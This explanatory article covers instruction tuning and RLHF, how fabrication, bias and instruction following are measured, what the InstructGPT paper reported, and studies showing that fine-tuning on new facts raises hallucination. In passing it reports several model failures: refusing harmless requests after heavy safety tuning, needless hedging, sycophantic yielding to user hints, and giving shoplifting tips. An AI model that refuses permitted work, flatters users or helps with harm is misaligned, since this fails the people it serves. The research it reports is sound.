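# Instruction tuning and its side effects: bias, fabricated facts and ignored instructions

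## What is instruction tuning, and how are its side effects measured?

Instruction tuning is the training that turns a language model that can only continue text into one that does what a user asks. A language model is a program that gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word) and writes by picking one token after another. Developers first train it to predict the next token on an enormous collection of text, mostly from the web. The result is a base model, which holds a great deal of information but has no particular tendency to answer questions. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude began as base models, and everything their developers did next is called post-training.

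Post-training can change more than its designers intend. The usual complaints are that tuned models make up facts, show bias and ignore instructions. These three complaints go back to a list that Ouyang, Wu and colleagues gave at the start of *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper in which OpenAI presented its InstructGPT models. Whether tuning is to blame depends on which stage of training one means and what one compares it with.

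### One prompt through four stages

A base model continues the text of a prompt, which may not result in an answer. Its training data includes many quizzes and worksheets, so if it is given the invented prompt "Name the capital of Australia. Answer in all lowercase," a likely continuation is another quiz item, perhaps "Name the capital of Austria. Answer in all uppercase." Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives a real example. Given the opening "The president of the united states in 2006 was", Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base supplied George W. Bush, then continued with text about the governor of Florida, gambling legislation and the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, a post-trained model, gave Bush's name and the dates of his two terms, then stopped.

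Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is the first step from one to the other. Developers collect instructions with good responses, here "canberra", and adjust the model's weights to make those responses more probable. The loss, which is the quantity that training pushes down, is the negative log-probability of the response given the instruction. In a slightly compressed form of the notation that Shi (2025) uses in *Optimising Language Models for Downstream Tasks*, it is:

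$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{n} \log P_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $x$ is the instruction, $y_t$ is the token at position $t$ of the response, $y_{<t}$ is the sequence of tokens before it, and $n$ is the length of the response. $P_\theta$ is the probability the model assigns when its weights are $\theta$. The right token adds about 0.7 to the loss if the model gives it a probability of one half, and 4.6 if the model gives it a probability of one in a hundred.

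The sum covers only the response. Lambert explains that developers mask the prompt so that the model learns to answer users rather than imitate them. In *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open recipe for post-training, masking system messages, user turns and tool outputs left 27 billion tokens, or 61% of the total, to train on. The formula has no term for truth, so training would lower the loss in the same way if the response in the data were "sydney".

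After SFT the model might write "canberra" on one try and "The capital of Australia is Canberra!" on the next. Preference training works on that difference. In its best-known form, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rank several responses to the same prompt (Ouyang and colleagues had their labellers rank between four and nine), and developers fit a second model to the rankings. This reward model gives each response a single number. A gap of one point between two responses corresponds to a 73% chance that a labeller prefers the higher one. The language model then trains to write responses that score well, under this objective:

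$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D},\, y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the language model in training, which generates responses $y$ to prompts $x$ from a dataset $\mathcal{D}$. $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over those prompts and responses, and $r_\phi(x,y)$ is the score from the reward model, which has weights $\phi$. $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen reference model, normally the SFT model from which this stage began. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average log-ratio between the two models' probabilities. It is zero when the probabilities are identical and grows as they diverge. $\beta$ sets how strongly the objective penalizes this divergence, and the whole second term is called the KL penalty.

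Shi gives two reasons for penalizing the language model when it moves away from the reference model. The reward model is only accurate on text like the text it learned from, and without a penalty the language model may collapse onto a few high-scoring answers. But the penalty only keeps the model close to the reference model, so if the SFT model already makes things up, staying close to it preserves that behavior.

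Current pipelines have more parts. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains on pairs of better and worse responses without a separate reward model. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards replaces the reward model with a check that the answer is correct, which suits mathematics and code. *Rufus-Air* has eight stages: SFT, six rounds of reinforcement learning on skills such as reasoning, instruction following and search, and then RLHF.

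Another organization may then train the finished assistant again, as when an insurer trains it on ten thousand claims letters. This further fine-tuning commonly uses the SFT loss, which in its plain form has no penalty for moving the model away from its starting point. Given the same prompt, the model might now write "Dear customer, the capital of Australia is Canberra," which is still correct but no longer in lowercase.

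Researchers disagree on how much the term "instruction tuning" covers. Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*, use it only for supervised training on instruction–response pairs and treat preference training separately. *Towards Alignment-Centric Paradigm* (2025), a survey, uses it for a whole pipeline, from building the dataset to adapting the model to a specialized domain. The definition can affect whether a claim is true. If a model starts flattering its users only after preference training, then "instruction tuning causes flattery" is true in the broad sense but false in the narrow one. It is safer to use the term in the narrow sense and call the whole process "post-training".

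### What counts as a failure

A fabrication, or hallucination, is a false or unsupported statement that a model presents as fact. Researchers test for fabrications in two settings. In a closed-domain test, the model receives a text, such as a report to summarise, and an evaluator checks the output for claims that the text does not contain. Even a true statement can fail this test, such as a summary that correctly names Australia's capital when the report never mentioned it. In a closed-book test, the model answers a question from memory, and the evaluator compares its answer with a known correct answer.

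Answering from memory and answering from a supplied document are different abilities. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) reports scores for fifteen models on both. OpenAI's o3 was accurate on 57% of closed-book questions and 36% of tasks with a supplied document, while Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Opus scored 31% and 62%. Which of the two is more factual therefore depends on the test. The 31% isn't an everyday success rate, because the closed-book test includes only questions that were hard for a set of open models. Accuracy also doesn't distinguish between inventing an answer and admitting to not having one.

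"Bias" can mean at least three things, and a model may do well on one and badly on another. Social bias means treating groups of people differently or repeating stereotypes about them. Two common tests for it are Winogender and CrowS-Pairs. Winogender changes the gender of a pronoun in sentences about occupations and checks whether the model links the pronoun to a different person. CrowS-Pairs checks whether a model assigns a higher probability to a stereotyped sentence than to a nearly identical one about another group.

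A cognitive bias is a systematic departure from rational judgement of the kind psychologists find in people. Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, tested models for such biases with matched prompts. One of these biases is anchoring, in which an irrelevant number influences a judgement. In the control prompt, they asked what share of a budget to allocate. In the treatment prompt, they first asked whether the share should exceed 74%. The score is the difference between the average answers to the two versions, on a scale from −1 to 1. A positive score means the model showed the bias a psychologist would predict, and zero means it showed none.

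A cue in the prompt can also sway a model's answer. Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Many Biases, One Circuit*, give the example of a user who adds "I think the answer is B" to a multiple-choice question with a different correct answer. Giving in to the user like this is a form of sycophancy. *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026) also covers true but irrelevant facts that point towards a wrong option, and worked examples with wrong labels. The measure is how often the cue changes the model's answer.

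Ignored instructions are hard to measure because people disagree about whether a reply was funny enough or too long. *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) introduced IFEval, which avoids this problem by using constraints that a short program can check. Its 541 prompts cover 25 kinds of constraint, such as all lowercase, no commas, a minimum number of words, or output in JSON, a standard data format. IFEval reports the share of individual instructions followed and the share of prompts in which every instruction was followed, so a response that meets two of three constraints gets partial credit on the first measure and none on the second. In November 2023, GPT-4 followed 84% of the instructions and fully satisfied 77% of the prompts.

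It also has a strict and a loose version. If the user wants an email to end with a certain postscript and the model puts that postscript in bold, strict scoring fails the email because of the asterisks. Loose scoring also checks variants of the response with the bold and italic marks, the first line or the last line removed, and passes the response if any variant complies. This corrects some unfair failures, but it also passes some responses that should fail, such as one that fits a word limit only after losing a line.

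IFEval checks only whether an answer follows the checkable instructions, so "sydney" would pass the lowercase check even if it were the wrong answer. Newer tests take two approaches, and *Cross-Relational Preference Learning for Better LLM Instruction Following* (2026) uses one test of each kind. IFBench has 58 kinds of checkable constraint. FollowBench includes style and content, so it needs another language model as judge, and that model also makes mistakes.

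### Compared with what?

A side effect is measured as the difference between two scores, and much confusion comes from not stating which model the "before" score belongs to. Comparing a base model with its tuned version shows what tuning did. Comparing a tuned model with the same model after more training shows only what the extra training did, and by itself doesn't show the effect of the original tuning. Comparing several runs of one recipe shows how much the result varies without any deliberate change. The term "base" can also mislead. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, use it for the models that vendors released, which already write out their reasoning and answer questions, so their before-and-after figures measure the effect of further fine-tuning.

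In the insurer example, with invented numbers, the base model follows 25 of 100 checkable instructions, the instruction-tuned assistant follows 80, and the insurer's model, fine-tuned from that assistant on claims letters, follows 60. The insurer's model therefore follows more than twice as many instructions as the base model but a quarter fewer than the assistant. The claim that "fine-tuned models ignore instructions" could be based on the comparison with the assistant but repeated as though it were based on the comparison with the base model.

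Comparing a base model with its tuned version is also difficult because the two respond to different kinds of prompt. A base model may fail a question because the prompt's format does not lead it to produce an answer. Ouyang and colleagues therefore tested GPT-3, their base model, both with the instruction alone and with a few examples added before it to get the model to follow instructions. Gupta and colleagues found that most base models follow cues in plain text, so a researcher who tested them only in chat format could also miss a bias they already had.

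Suppose the insurer repeats its training with a different random seed, the number that determines things like the order of the examples. The new model might follow 72 instructions, or 51. Real spreads can be this wide. Kirouane and Petrocheilos trained one configuration three times to reason in Greek, changing only the seed. Accuracy was 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4%, and the share of responses without the requested answer line was 10%, 41% and 3%. The usual error bar for a test of 1,000 questions, about 3.4 points either way, covers chance in the choice of questions but not variation between training runs, so a team that trains once can't tell whether its result is typical. One bad run accounts for nearly all the spread in these three, so the cause may be an occasional failure more than variation in every run.

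*Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) reports a similar problem with harmful output. In the most extreme case, a small Llama model trained on the same data with the same settings could score 0.73 or 0.82 for harmfulness, depending on the seed. The size of the increase was therefore uncertain, but the score rose well above its starting point in every case.

Scores also vary slightly when a test is rerun on an unchanged model. Lambert gives a typical standard deviation of 0.88 points for IFEval, against 0.16 for PopQA, a test of factual recall. A one-point drop on IFEval is therefore weak evidence that a model has become worse at following instructions.

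Volatility is variation in the size or direction of a side effect across models, datasets, random seeds and tests. It refers to the change caused by training, not the model's final score. Itzhak and colleagues measure variation across seeds as the standard deviation of a bias score over three runs. They also report that tuning moved two models in opposite directions on one measure of belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable. Google's T5 went from −0.03 to 0.50, while OLMo, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, went from 0.04 to −0.32. The two models were trained on different instruction data and different pretraining text, so it is unclear from these scores which of the two caused the difference.

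## What did the InstructGPT paper of 2022 find?

The InstructGPT paper describes invented facts, bias and ignored instructions as problems of prompted large language models, and the popular claim that tuning causes them reverses this. Ouyang and colleagues first note that people can prompt large language models to do many tasks by giving a few examples. They then write that "these models" often show "unintended behaviors such as making up facts, generating biased or toxic text", or fail to do what the user asked. "These models" refers to the prompted models in the previous sentence. The six papers they cite in support, from 2020 and 2021, are about language models in general.

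The InstructGPT paper attributes these failures to next-token prediction, which is a different goal from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), which announced the InstructGPT models, gives the same explanation for GPT-3's untruthful and toxic outputs. Both propose tuning as the solution, but how well it worked differed for each failure.

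### How the study worked

Ouyang and colleagues started from GPT-3 models with 1.3 billion, 6 billion and 175 billion parameters (the model's adjustable weights). They hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI, choosing people who did well on a screening test for spotting sensitive or harmful content. The contractors wrote responses to about 13,000 prompts for the SFT data, and their rankings of responses to 33,000 prompts were used to train the reward model. The reinforcement learning stage used 31,000 prompts with no human labels. Most of the prompts came from OpenAI's customers, and over 96% of the data was in English.

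The study shows what each training stage did by comparing GPT-3 given only the instruction, GPT-3 given some examples first, the SFT model, and a model trained with RLHF on top of SFT. A last version, the one normally called "InstructGPT", was trained with some of GPT-3's original training text mixed into the RLHF stage to limit losses on other benchmarks.

Labellers preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time, and to GPT-3 with examples in its prompt 71% of the time. They also preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the largest GPT-3. A separate group of labellers who hadn't produced any training data had similar preferences, so the results weren't only due to judges rating a model trained on their own work.

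But people can prefer a false answer, so the labellers also marked each response for specific faults, such as made-up information or a broken constraint. Ouyang and colleagues told the labellers to put helpfulness above truthfulness and harmlessness when producing training data. The reward model therefore learned from comparisons in which a helpful answer with a mistake could be ranked above a more careful one. In the final evaluation, the labellers put truthfulness and harmlessness first.

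### Made-up facts

In closed-domain tasks such as summarisation, InstructGPT made up information in 21% of its responses, against 41% for GPT-3.

One sample prompt in the paper's appendix shows what the labellers were marking. It supplied a news passage about unemployment and asked for one positive and one negative trend, as bullet points in a set format. GPT-3 ignored the format and continued the article, adding statistics on long-term unemployment and a quotation from an economist that were not in the passage. InstructGPT wrote two correctly formatted bullet points but got a fact wrong. Its positive trend was that recent job gains had been larger than in earlier months, but according to the passage, the pace of gains had slowed.

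OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* gives closed-domain hallucination rates of 41% for GPT-3, 8% for the SFT model and 17% for InstructGPT. The paper puts InstructGPT's rate at 21%, and OpenAI does not explain the discrepancy. On either figure, InstructGPT made things up less often than GPT-3 but at least twice as often as the model trained with SFT alone.

The SFT model may have fabricated less than InstructGPT because its answers contained less information, so the comparison doesn't establish that RLHF taught the model to fabricate. Some evidence comes from TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions, such as whether coughing can stop a heart attack. An automatic grader scored the largest models' answers for truth and informativeness. In the standard question-and-answer format, 52% of the SFT model's answers were true, but only 27% were both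 true and informative. For InstructGPT, the figures were 71% and 69%. TruthfulQA is a different test from the closed-domain one, so these results only suggest an explanation. The training priorities described above could also have contributed, since they favoured what labellers found helpful over strict accuracy.

TruthfulQA tests whether a model states falsehoods from memory, which the closed-domain figure does not measure. Human graders judged the RLHF models truthful and informative slightly more often than GPT-3. The gain was statistically significant, but it was slightly smaller when the researchers left out questions that the test's creators had selected because GPT-3 got them wrong.

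The one exception was the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT, which did slightly worse than GPT-3 of the same size. Ouyang and colleagues do not explain this, but their automatic scores suggest the cause was the original training text that they mixed back in. At this size, 31% of GPT-3's answers were rated true. RLHF without the added text raised that to 55%, but RLHF with it scored 30%. At 175 billion parameters, the added text lowered the score only from 76% to 71%. They warn that mixing in pretraining data may bring back undesirable behaviour found in that data. These scores are only a rough guide because the automatic grader overstated the gains from RLHF, as two of TruthfulQA's creators told them.

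### Following instructions

The labellers judged that InstructGPT attempted the right task and kept to explicit constraints, such as a limit of two paragraphs, more often than GPT-3 did. The experiment contradicts the complaint about ignored instructions more directly than the other two complaints in the popular claim.

Ouyang and colleagues also fine-tuned the largest GPT-3 on about a million examples each from FLAN and T0, two public collections of language tasks rewritten as instructions. The resulting models did about as well as GPT-3 with a good prompt, and worse than the SFT model trained on the labellers' 13,000 or so prompts. Labellers preferred InstructGPT to the FLAN model 78% of the time and to the T0 model 79% of the time. The researchers' explanation was that public datasets favour tasks that are easy to score, such as classification and question answering. These made up only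 about 18% of customers' prompts, while more than half asked for open-ended writing or brainstorming.

The improvement extended unevenly to some requests that were rare in the training data. When asked in Swedish for a short story about a frog travelling to ancient Greece, GPT-3 produced more writing prompts in Swedish. InstructGPT wrote the story, but mostly in English, and used the Swedish word for frog, calling it "the groda".

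### Toxic and biased text

To measure toxicity, Ouyang and colleagues gave the models the openings of sentences from a dataset called RealToxicityPrompts and scored the continuations with Perspective API, an automatic toxicity classifier. They ran this test three times: with no instruction, with an instruction to be polite, respectful and unbiased, and with an instruction to be as biased and offensive as possible. They used the same three conditions for Winogender and CrowS-Pairs, the two tests of social bias described earlier. The results for the largest models were:

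| Instruction | Toxicity, GPT-3 | Toxicity, InstructGPT | Winogender entropy, GPT-3 | Winogender entropy, InstructGPT | CrowS-Pairs entropy, GPT-3 | CrowS-Pairs entropy, InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.231 | 0.234 | 0.735 | 0.737 | 0.410 | 0.413 |
| Be respectful | 0.233 | 0.196 | 0.796 | 0.696 | 0.362 | 0.243 |
| Be offensive | 0.285 | 0.400 | 0.783 | 0.690 | 0.353 | 0.205 |

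Without an instruction, InstructGPT was about as toxic as GPT-3. When asked to be respectful, it produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3, and its average toxicity score was about 16% lower. When asked to be offensive, it was much more toxic than GPT-3. The 6-billion-parameter version scored 0.51, about twice GPT-3's 0.26.

GPT-3, by contrast, hardly responded to requests to be respectful and only a little to requests to be offensive. The toxicity result is therefore largely another result about instruction following. Tuning gave users more control over how toxic the text was, but had little effect on toxicity when they requested neither respect nor offence.

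The bias results need more care, because the measure is entropy, which is a measure of uncertainty. Each test item offers two versions of a sentence, for example one in which a mechanic tells a customer that "he" has finished the repair and one in which "she" has. The researchers took the probability the model gave to each version, scaled the two so that they added up to one, and calculated:

$$H = -\sum_{i} P_i \log_2 P_i$$

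If the model gives each version a probability of 0.5, the entropy is 1 bit, the highest possible value for two options. If it gives 0.9 to one and 0.1 to the other, the entropy is about 0.47 bits. If it gives one version a probability of 1, the entropy is zero. Ouyang and colleagues treated high entropy as a lack of bias, reasoning that an unbiased model should give both versions the same probability.

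The formula gives the same result if the two probabilities swap places. A model that gives "he" a probability of 0.9 for the mechanic scores 0.47 bits, and so does a model that gives "she" 0.9. The score therefore can't distinguish a model that favours the stereotype on every item from one that goes against it on every item, or from one whose strong preferences have nothing to do with stereotypes. For example, the two sentences in one CrowS-Pairs item differ only in whether a hard worker is called Carl or Jerome, and a model might give one a higher probability because that name is more common in its training text.

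In the table, an instruction to be respectful reduced InstructGPT's entropy on CrowS-Pairs from 0.413 to 0.243, the value it would have if the model gave one sentence of every pair a probability of about 96%. An instruction to be offensive reduced it to 0.205. The two instructions moved toxicity in opposite directions but both lowered entropy, which suggests that entropy does not track prejudice. The InstructGPT paper interprets the result as a sign that instructions made the models more certain of their outputs, whether or not those outputs were stereotypical.

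Entropy was lower still in the models without the added pretraining text. With no instruction, the largest SFT model had an entropy of 0.503 on Winogender and 0.241 on CrowS-Pairs, compared with GPT-3's 0.735 and 0.410. The researchers trained the SFT models for sixteen passes over the demonstrations, although the models had begun to overfit after one. The extra training could have made them more certain about almost anything. Mixing in pretraining text brought InstructGPT's entropy back almost exactly to GPT-3's level.

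The paper's conclusion that bias did not improve is correct by its own measure, but it is weak evidence about whether stereotyping increased or decreased. A better test would count how often the model preferred the stereotyped sentence.

### The mistakes that remained

Ouyang and colleagues describe three kinds of simple mistake they noticed while using the largest InstructGPT model, but they did not count how often these happened. They picked the example questions to illustrate the mistakes, but did not pick the outputs.

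One of InstructGPT's mistakes was accepting a false premise. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it replied that there was no clear answer but that some experts believed a sock helped the brain come out of its altered state. GPT-3 also accepted the premise, answering that a person eating socks tastes "the essence of enlightenment". The InstructGPT paper suggests that InstructGPT may have made this mistake because few prompts in its training data contained false assumptions.

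Another failure was needless hedging. When asked what happens if someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT replied that there were too many unpredictable factors to be sure, then listed some possibilities, such as knocking the pumpkin over or obliterating it. GPT-3 answered that the pumpkin would pull the cannonball in because pumpkins are strong magnets. The authors partly blame how they trained InstructGPT. They had told labellers to reward humility about what one knows, the labellers may have favoured answers that hedged, and the reward model may have learned to score hedging highly. If they are right, the hedging is a side effect of tuning, though a milder fault than GPT-3's fabrication.

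The model also did worse when a request had several constraints, such as listing ten films made in the 1930s and set in France, or when a constraint was hard for language models, such as writing a fixed number of sentences. Ouyang and colleagues did not explain why. They thought that collecting training examples designed to make the model fail could greatly reduce both the hedging and the acceptance of false premises.

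According to the paper, perhaps the model's greatest limitation was that it usually did what users asked, even when this could cause harm. Asked how to shoplift without being caught, InstructGPT gave tips. GPT-3's reply was safer only because it was useless, as it merely listed other questions, including how to get away with murder. *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, a later study, reports that several popular models tuned with an emphasis on helpfulness were highly unsafe. It found that models became substantially safer when about 3% of the fine-tuning examples demonstrated safe behaviour, but that with too many such examples they began to refuse harmless requests that resembled dangerous ones. This suggests that the problem depends a great deal on what the instruction data contains.

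### Which version of the claim is right?

The claim that instruction-tuned models make up facts, show bias and ignore instructions is true if it means that tuned models still do these things. The InstructGPT paper supports this, reporting that the model was neither fully aligned nor fully safe and that it still invented facts and produced toxic or biased text. The 21% hallucination rate alone shows that it invented facts.

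They could also mean that tuning causes these failures, but the paper's headline results give little support to this. GPT-3 already had all of them, and after tuning the model made up closed-domain facts about half as often and followed more instructions. OpenAI argued that tuning mostly "unlocks" abilities the base model already had, because it used less than 2% of the computing power and data that pretraining did. That argument is suggestive at best, since a small amount of training can change behaviour a lot, as it did in turning GPT-3 into InstructGPT.

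The results suggest that tuning reduced some failures, left others about the same, and made a few worse. The model became more toxic when asked to be, more willing to help with harmful tasks and, if the authors' guess is right, more inclined to hedge. A single stage could also have a different effect from the whole process, as the rise in closed-domain fabrication between SFT and InstructGPT shows.

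More recent results, such as those in *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025), are hard to connect with that rise. The paper compares models with and without large-scale reinforcement learning on TruthfulQA and two other hallucination tests, but four of its six pairs compare an ordinary instruction-tuned model with one that developers had fine-tuned on reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1, a model trained with reinforcement learning. Those four fine-tuned models learned by imitation, so a difference between them and the ordinary models doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning.

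### How later work cites the paper

Later publications mostly get the direction of the original claim right. *Understanding LLMs* (2024), a survey, describes false and biased output as a problem of models trained on internet data and presents alignment tuning as the remedy. It emphasizes harmful training data more than Ouyang and colleagues do, and the next-token objective less. Türkoğlu (2026), in *Large Language Models*, a guide for engineers, reports the results with their conditions. He explains that the hallucination rates of 21% and 41% concern information absent from a supplied text, that toxicity improved only when the model was asked to be respectful, and that the bias tests showed no significant improvement. Press coverage at the time was also fairly careful. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls out new text generating models* reported that InstructGPT was no less biased than GPT-3 and could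 be easier to misuse.

The review *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026) wrongly describes the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT as "distilled from" the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. Distillation means training a small model to imitate a larger one, but Ouyang and colleagues used data from people to fine-tune a GPT-3 model that already had 1.3 billion parameters. The review also credits the labellers' preference for this model to fine-tuning on human demonstrations, leaving out the RLHF stage that followed.

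Whether RLHF reduces hallucination is harder to say, because the answer depends on which model InstructGPT is compared with. *Exploring the Knowledge Mismatch Hypothesis* (2024) takes the InstructGPT results to suggest that RLHF can help reduce it. This is reasonable if the comparison is with GPT-3, though that comparison includes the effect of SFT. If the comparison is with the SFT model, it is just as reasonable to conclude that RLHF made hallucination worse. *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023) argues that RLHF can reduce hallucination caused by SFT, since the model no longer has to imitate answers that someone else wrote. InstructGPT's closed-domain figures point the other way, but the survey cites GPT-4 as its evidence, so the two sets of results conflict and the survey has not misread the paper.

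The "InstructGPT" models on OpenAI's API (the service through which customers send prompts to its models) were not the ones in the paper, which is a further problem for work that tests them there. OpenAI said in its announcement that the deployed versions used the same human feedback data but a slightly different training method, though the difference could be larger than that suggests. A blog post originally titled "Mysteries of mode collapse due to RLHF" attributed odd behaviour in text-davinci-002, one of the models on the API, to RLHF. The same writer's follow-up, *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse*, reported evidence from several credible sources that OpenAI had not trained that model with RLHF. The observations of the model's behaviour were still valid, but they were no longer evidence about what RLHF does.

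## Can fine-tuning on new facts make a model fabricate?

At least in controlled experiments, when supervised fine-tuning teaches a model facts it did not learn in pretraining, the model starts giving wrong answers to questions it used to get right. The damage is slight at first and grows as the model learns the new facts. The cause is less certain, and most of the evidence comes from quiz questions, with much less from ordinary instruction data.

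Several researchers suspected that training on unfamiliar facts teaches a model to state things it doesn't know, because the SFT loss rewards every response in the data, whether or not the base model had any grounds for it. The InstructGPT results are little help in testing this, because Ouyang and colleagues compared whole training stages and did not vary how many unfamiliar facts the labellers' answers contained.

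### Sorting facts by what the model knows

In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized base model from Google, to test whether training on new facts makes a model fabricate. They used EntityQuestions, a set of short factual questions built from the Wikidata database. Before fine-tuning, they had to find out which questions the model could already answer correctly.

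For each question they wrote ten prompts, each with four randomly chosen examples. From each prompt they took one "greedy" answer, which the model produces by always picking the most probable next token, and 16 answers sampled with some randomness. The resulting 170 answers per question gave them four grades of knowledge:

| Grade | Greedy answers | Sampled answers | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known | Always correct | Not needed | Who founded Science of Mind? (Ernest Holmes) |
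| Maybe known | Sometimes correct | Not needed | What is the capital of Toledo District? (Punta Gorda) |
| Weakly known | Never correct | Sometimes correct | What kind of work does Scott McGrew do? (Journalist) |
| Unknown | Never correct | Never correct | Where is Benedict located? (Hubbard County) |

They then fine-tuned the model on sets of 6,142 questions for up to 50 epochs (passes through the data), changing only the share of unknown facts. No subject or answer in the training questions appeared in the test questions, so learning the new facts couldn't help the model on the test. If its score fell, it was getting worse at using what it already knew.

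The study can treat lost accuracy as a measure of hallucination because the training data always contains an answer, so a model that can no longer produce the right answer will normally produce a wrong one. This measure is narrower than the everyday meaning of hallucination because it leaves out made-up claims about things the model never knew.

The model was slow to learn unknown facts. Its accuracy on separate development questions peaked after five to ten epochs, when it had learned most of the known examples and only a few of the unknown ones. At that point, retraining without the unknown examples made almost no difference to accuracy. By the fiftieth epoch, the model had learned all the examples, and the unknown ones had lowered its accuracy in proportion to their share of the data.

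The clearest case is a model trained only on unknown facts. Its accuracy on highly known test questions fell from 95.6% at the early stopping point to 55.8% at the end of training. Long training alone can't explain this drop, because accuracy fell only from 98.7% to 98.4% in a model trained for just as long on highly known facts.

Gekhman and colleagues summarised the pattern with a linear regression across all their mixtures and epochs:

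$$\text{accuracy} = 36.9 + 7.3\,\frac{N_{\text{known}}}{|D|} - 8.3\,\frac{N_{\text{unknown}}}{|D|}$$

Here $|D|$ is the size of the training set, and the two $N$ terms count the known and unknown examples the model has learned so far. Take a dataset that is half known and half unknown. If the model has learned all of the known half and none of the unknown half, the predicted accuracy is 36.9 + 7.3 × 0.5 = 40.55%. Once it has learned the unknown half too, the prediction loses 8.3 × 0.5 = 4.15 points and comes to 36.4%. In the actual half-and-half run, accuracy went from 43.0% at early stopping to 38.8% at the end. The regression puts both levels too low but gets the size of the fall almost exactly right. (All these scores look poor because a third of the test questions were about facts the model never knew.)

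The model also made more errors on types of question that were absent from the training data. For example, training on unknown facts about where places are could lead to more errors about who founded a company. Accuracy fell less on these types, by at most 6 points compared with 14 for the trained types, but Gekhman and colleagues took the drop as a sign that the model was learning a general behaviour of answering without grounds.

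### A control without new facts

Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, propose a different explanation, that the model is forgetting. They repeated the experiment on openly available models, mainly a 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5. They trained the models on 8,000 highly known facts and 8,000 unknown ones, then tested them on highly known facts held out of training.

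In the first epoch or two, the model learned the question-and-answer format, and its accuracy on the held-out facts reached 93%. As it then began to learn the unknown facts, held-out accuracy fell to 78%, levelling off once the model had learned them all. When the researchers trained the same model on the known facts alone, held-out accuracy stayed stable and finished at about 96%. This is good evidence that the new facts caused the loss, rather than learning the task.

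Two larger models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, scored 11 to 12 points lower than versions of themselves trained only on known facts. Scores fell more on facts that a model knew less firmly. On "maybe known" questions, the small Qwen model's score dropped from about 64% to 43%.

Training on familiar facts can also do harm. In the same experiments, the model trained only on highly known facts got worse at weakly known ones, from roughly 16% to below 5%. Li, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Gradual Learning*, trained two models only on "maybe known" facts and then graded their knowledge again. Of the facts each model had known well, 9% dropped to weakly known or unknown in Qwen2-7B, compared with 1% in LLaMA3-8B. Some facts change grade by chance on retesting, but Li and colleagues checked this and concluded that chance did not account for most of the changes. New facts are therefore a major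 cause of this kind of forgetting, but probably not the only one, and the effect of the other causes depends on the model.

### Habit, capacity or interference?

Kaplan and colleagues compared three explanations for the loss.

The first explanation is the learned habit that Gekhman's team suggested. SFT rewards the model for answering every question, even those it has no basis for answering, so it becomes more likely to give ungrounded answers. Tests that reward guessing may encourage the same habit. If this habit were the only cause, any unknown fact should do about as much harm as any other.

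Another possibility is limited capacity. A model has a finite number of weights, so new facts might push out old ones. If so, the damage should be spread widely and grow with the number of new facts, whatever they are about.

The third explanation is interference. A model represents similar things in similar ways, so changing its answer about one town may change its answers about towns with similar names. If this is right, fine-tuning should mostly damage the model's recall of facts that resemble the new ones.

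To separate these, the researchers invented places and taught the model which country each was in. Some names were assembled from pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena", from Bergamo and Pasadena. Others were random identifiers, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". Everything else was the same, including the question and the list of countries. The model learned all of the new facts in both conditions.

After fine-tuning on a million invented facts about name-like places, the model was 39 points less accurate on real places it had known. With random identifiers instead, accuracy fell by 0 to 4 points, however many identifiers there were. Replacing the real countries in the answers with invented ones or random labels made little difference. Accuracy still fell by 38 to 41 points with name-like places and by about 4 with identifiers.

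A simple shortage of capacity is unlikely to explain this, since a million arbitrary identifiers should also use a lot of capacity. A general habit of answering without grounds also seems unlikely, because the model had no more basis for placing "Loc_fcfb46ee" in Greece than for placing Bergadena there. The model might still have learned a narrower habit of guessing only when a question contains something that looks like an unfamiliar town. An identifier would not trigger that habit.

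In a second experiment, the researchers created names of intermediate strangeness by replacing one or two pieces of each name-like place name with pieces of random identifiers. Before fine-tuning, they used cosine similarity to compare the base model's internal representations of these names with its representations of real cities. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors pointing in the same direction and 0 for unrelated ones. The researchers then taught the model 10,000 facts of each kind.

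| New places | Similarity to real cities before training | Accuracy lost on known places (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random identifiers | 0.45 | 2.1 |
| Names with two pieces replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 |
| Names with one piece replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 |
| Name-like | 0.71 | 10.3 |

The model forgot more when the new places were more similar to real cities. Four conditions on one relation in one small model are limited evidence, but this order is what we would expect if interference caused the forgetting, and the similarity existed before training started.

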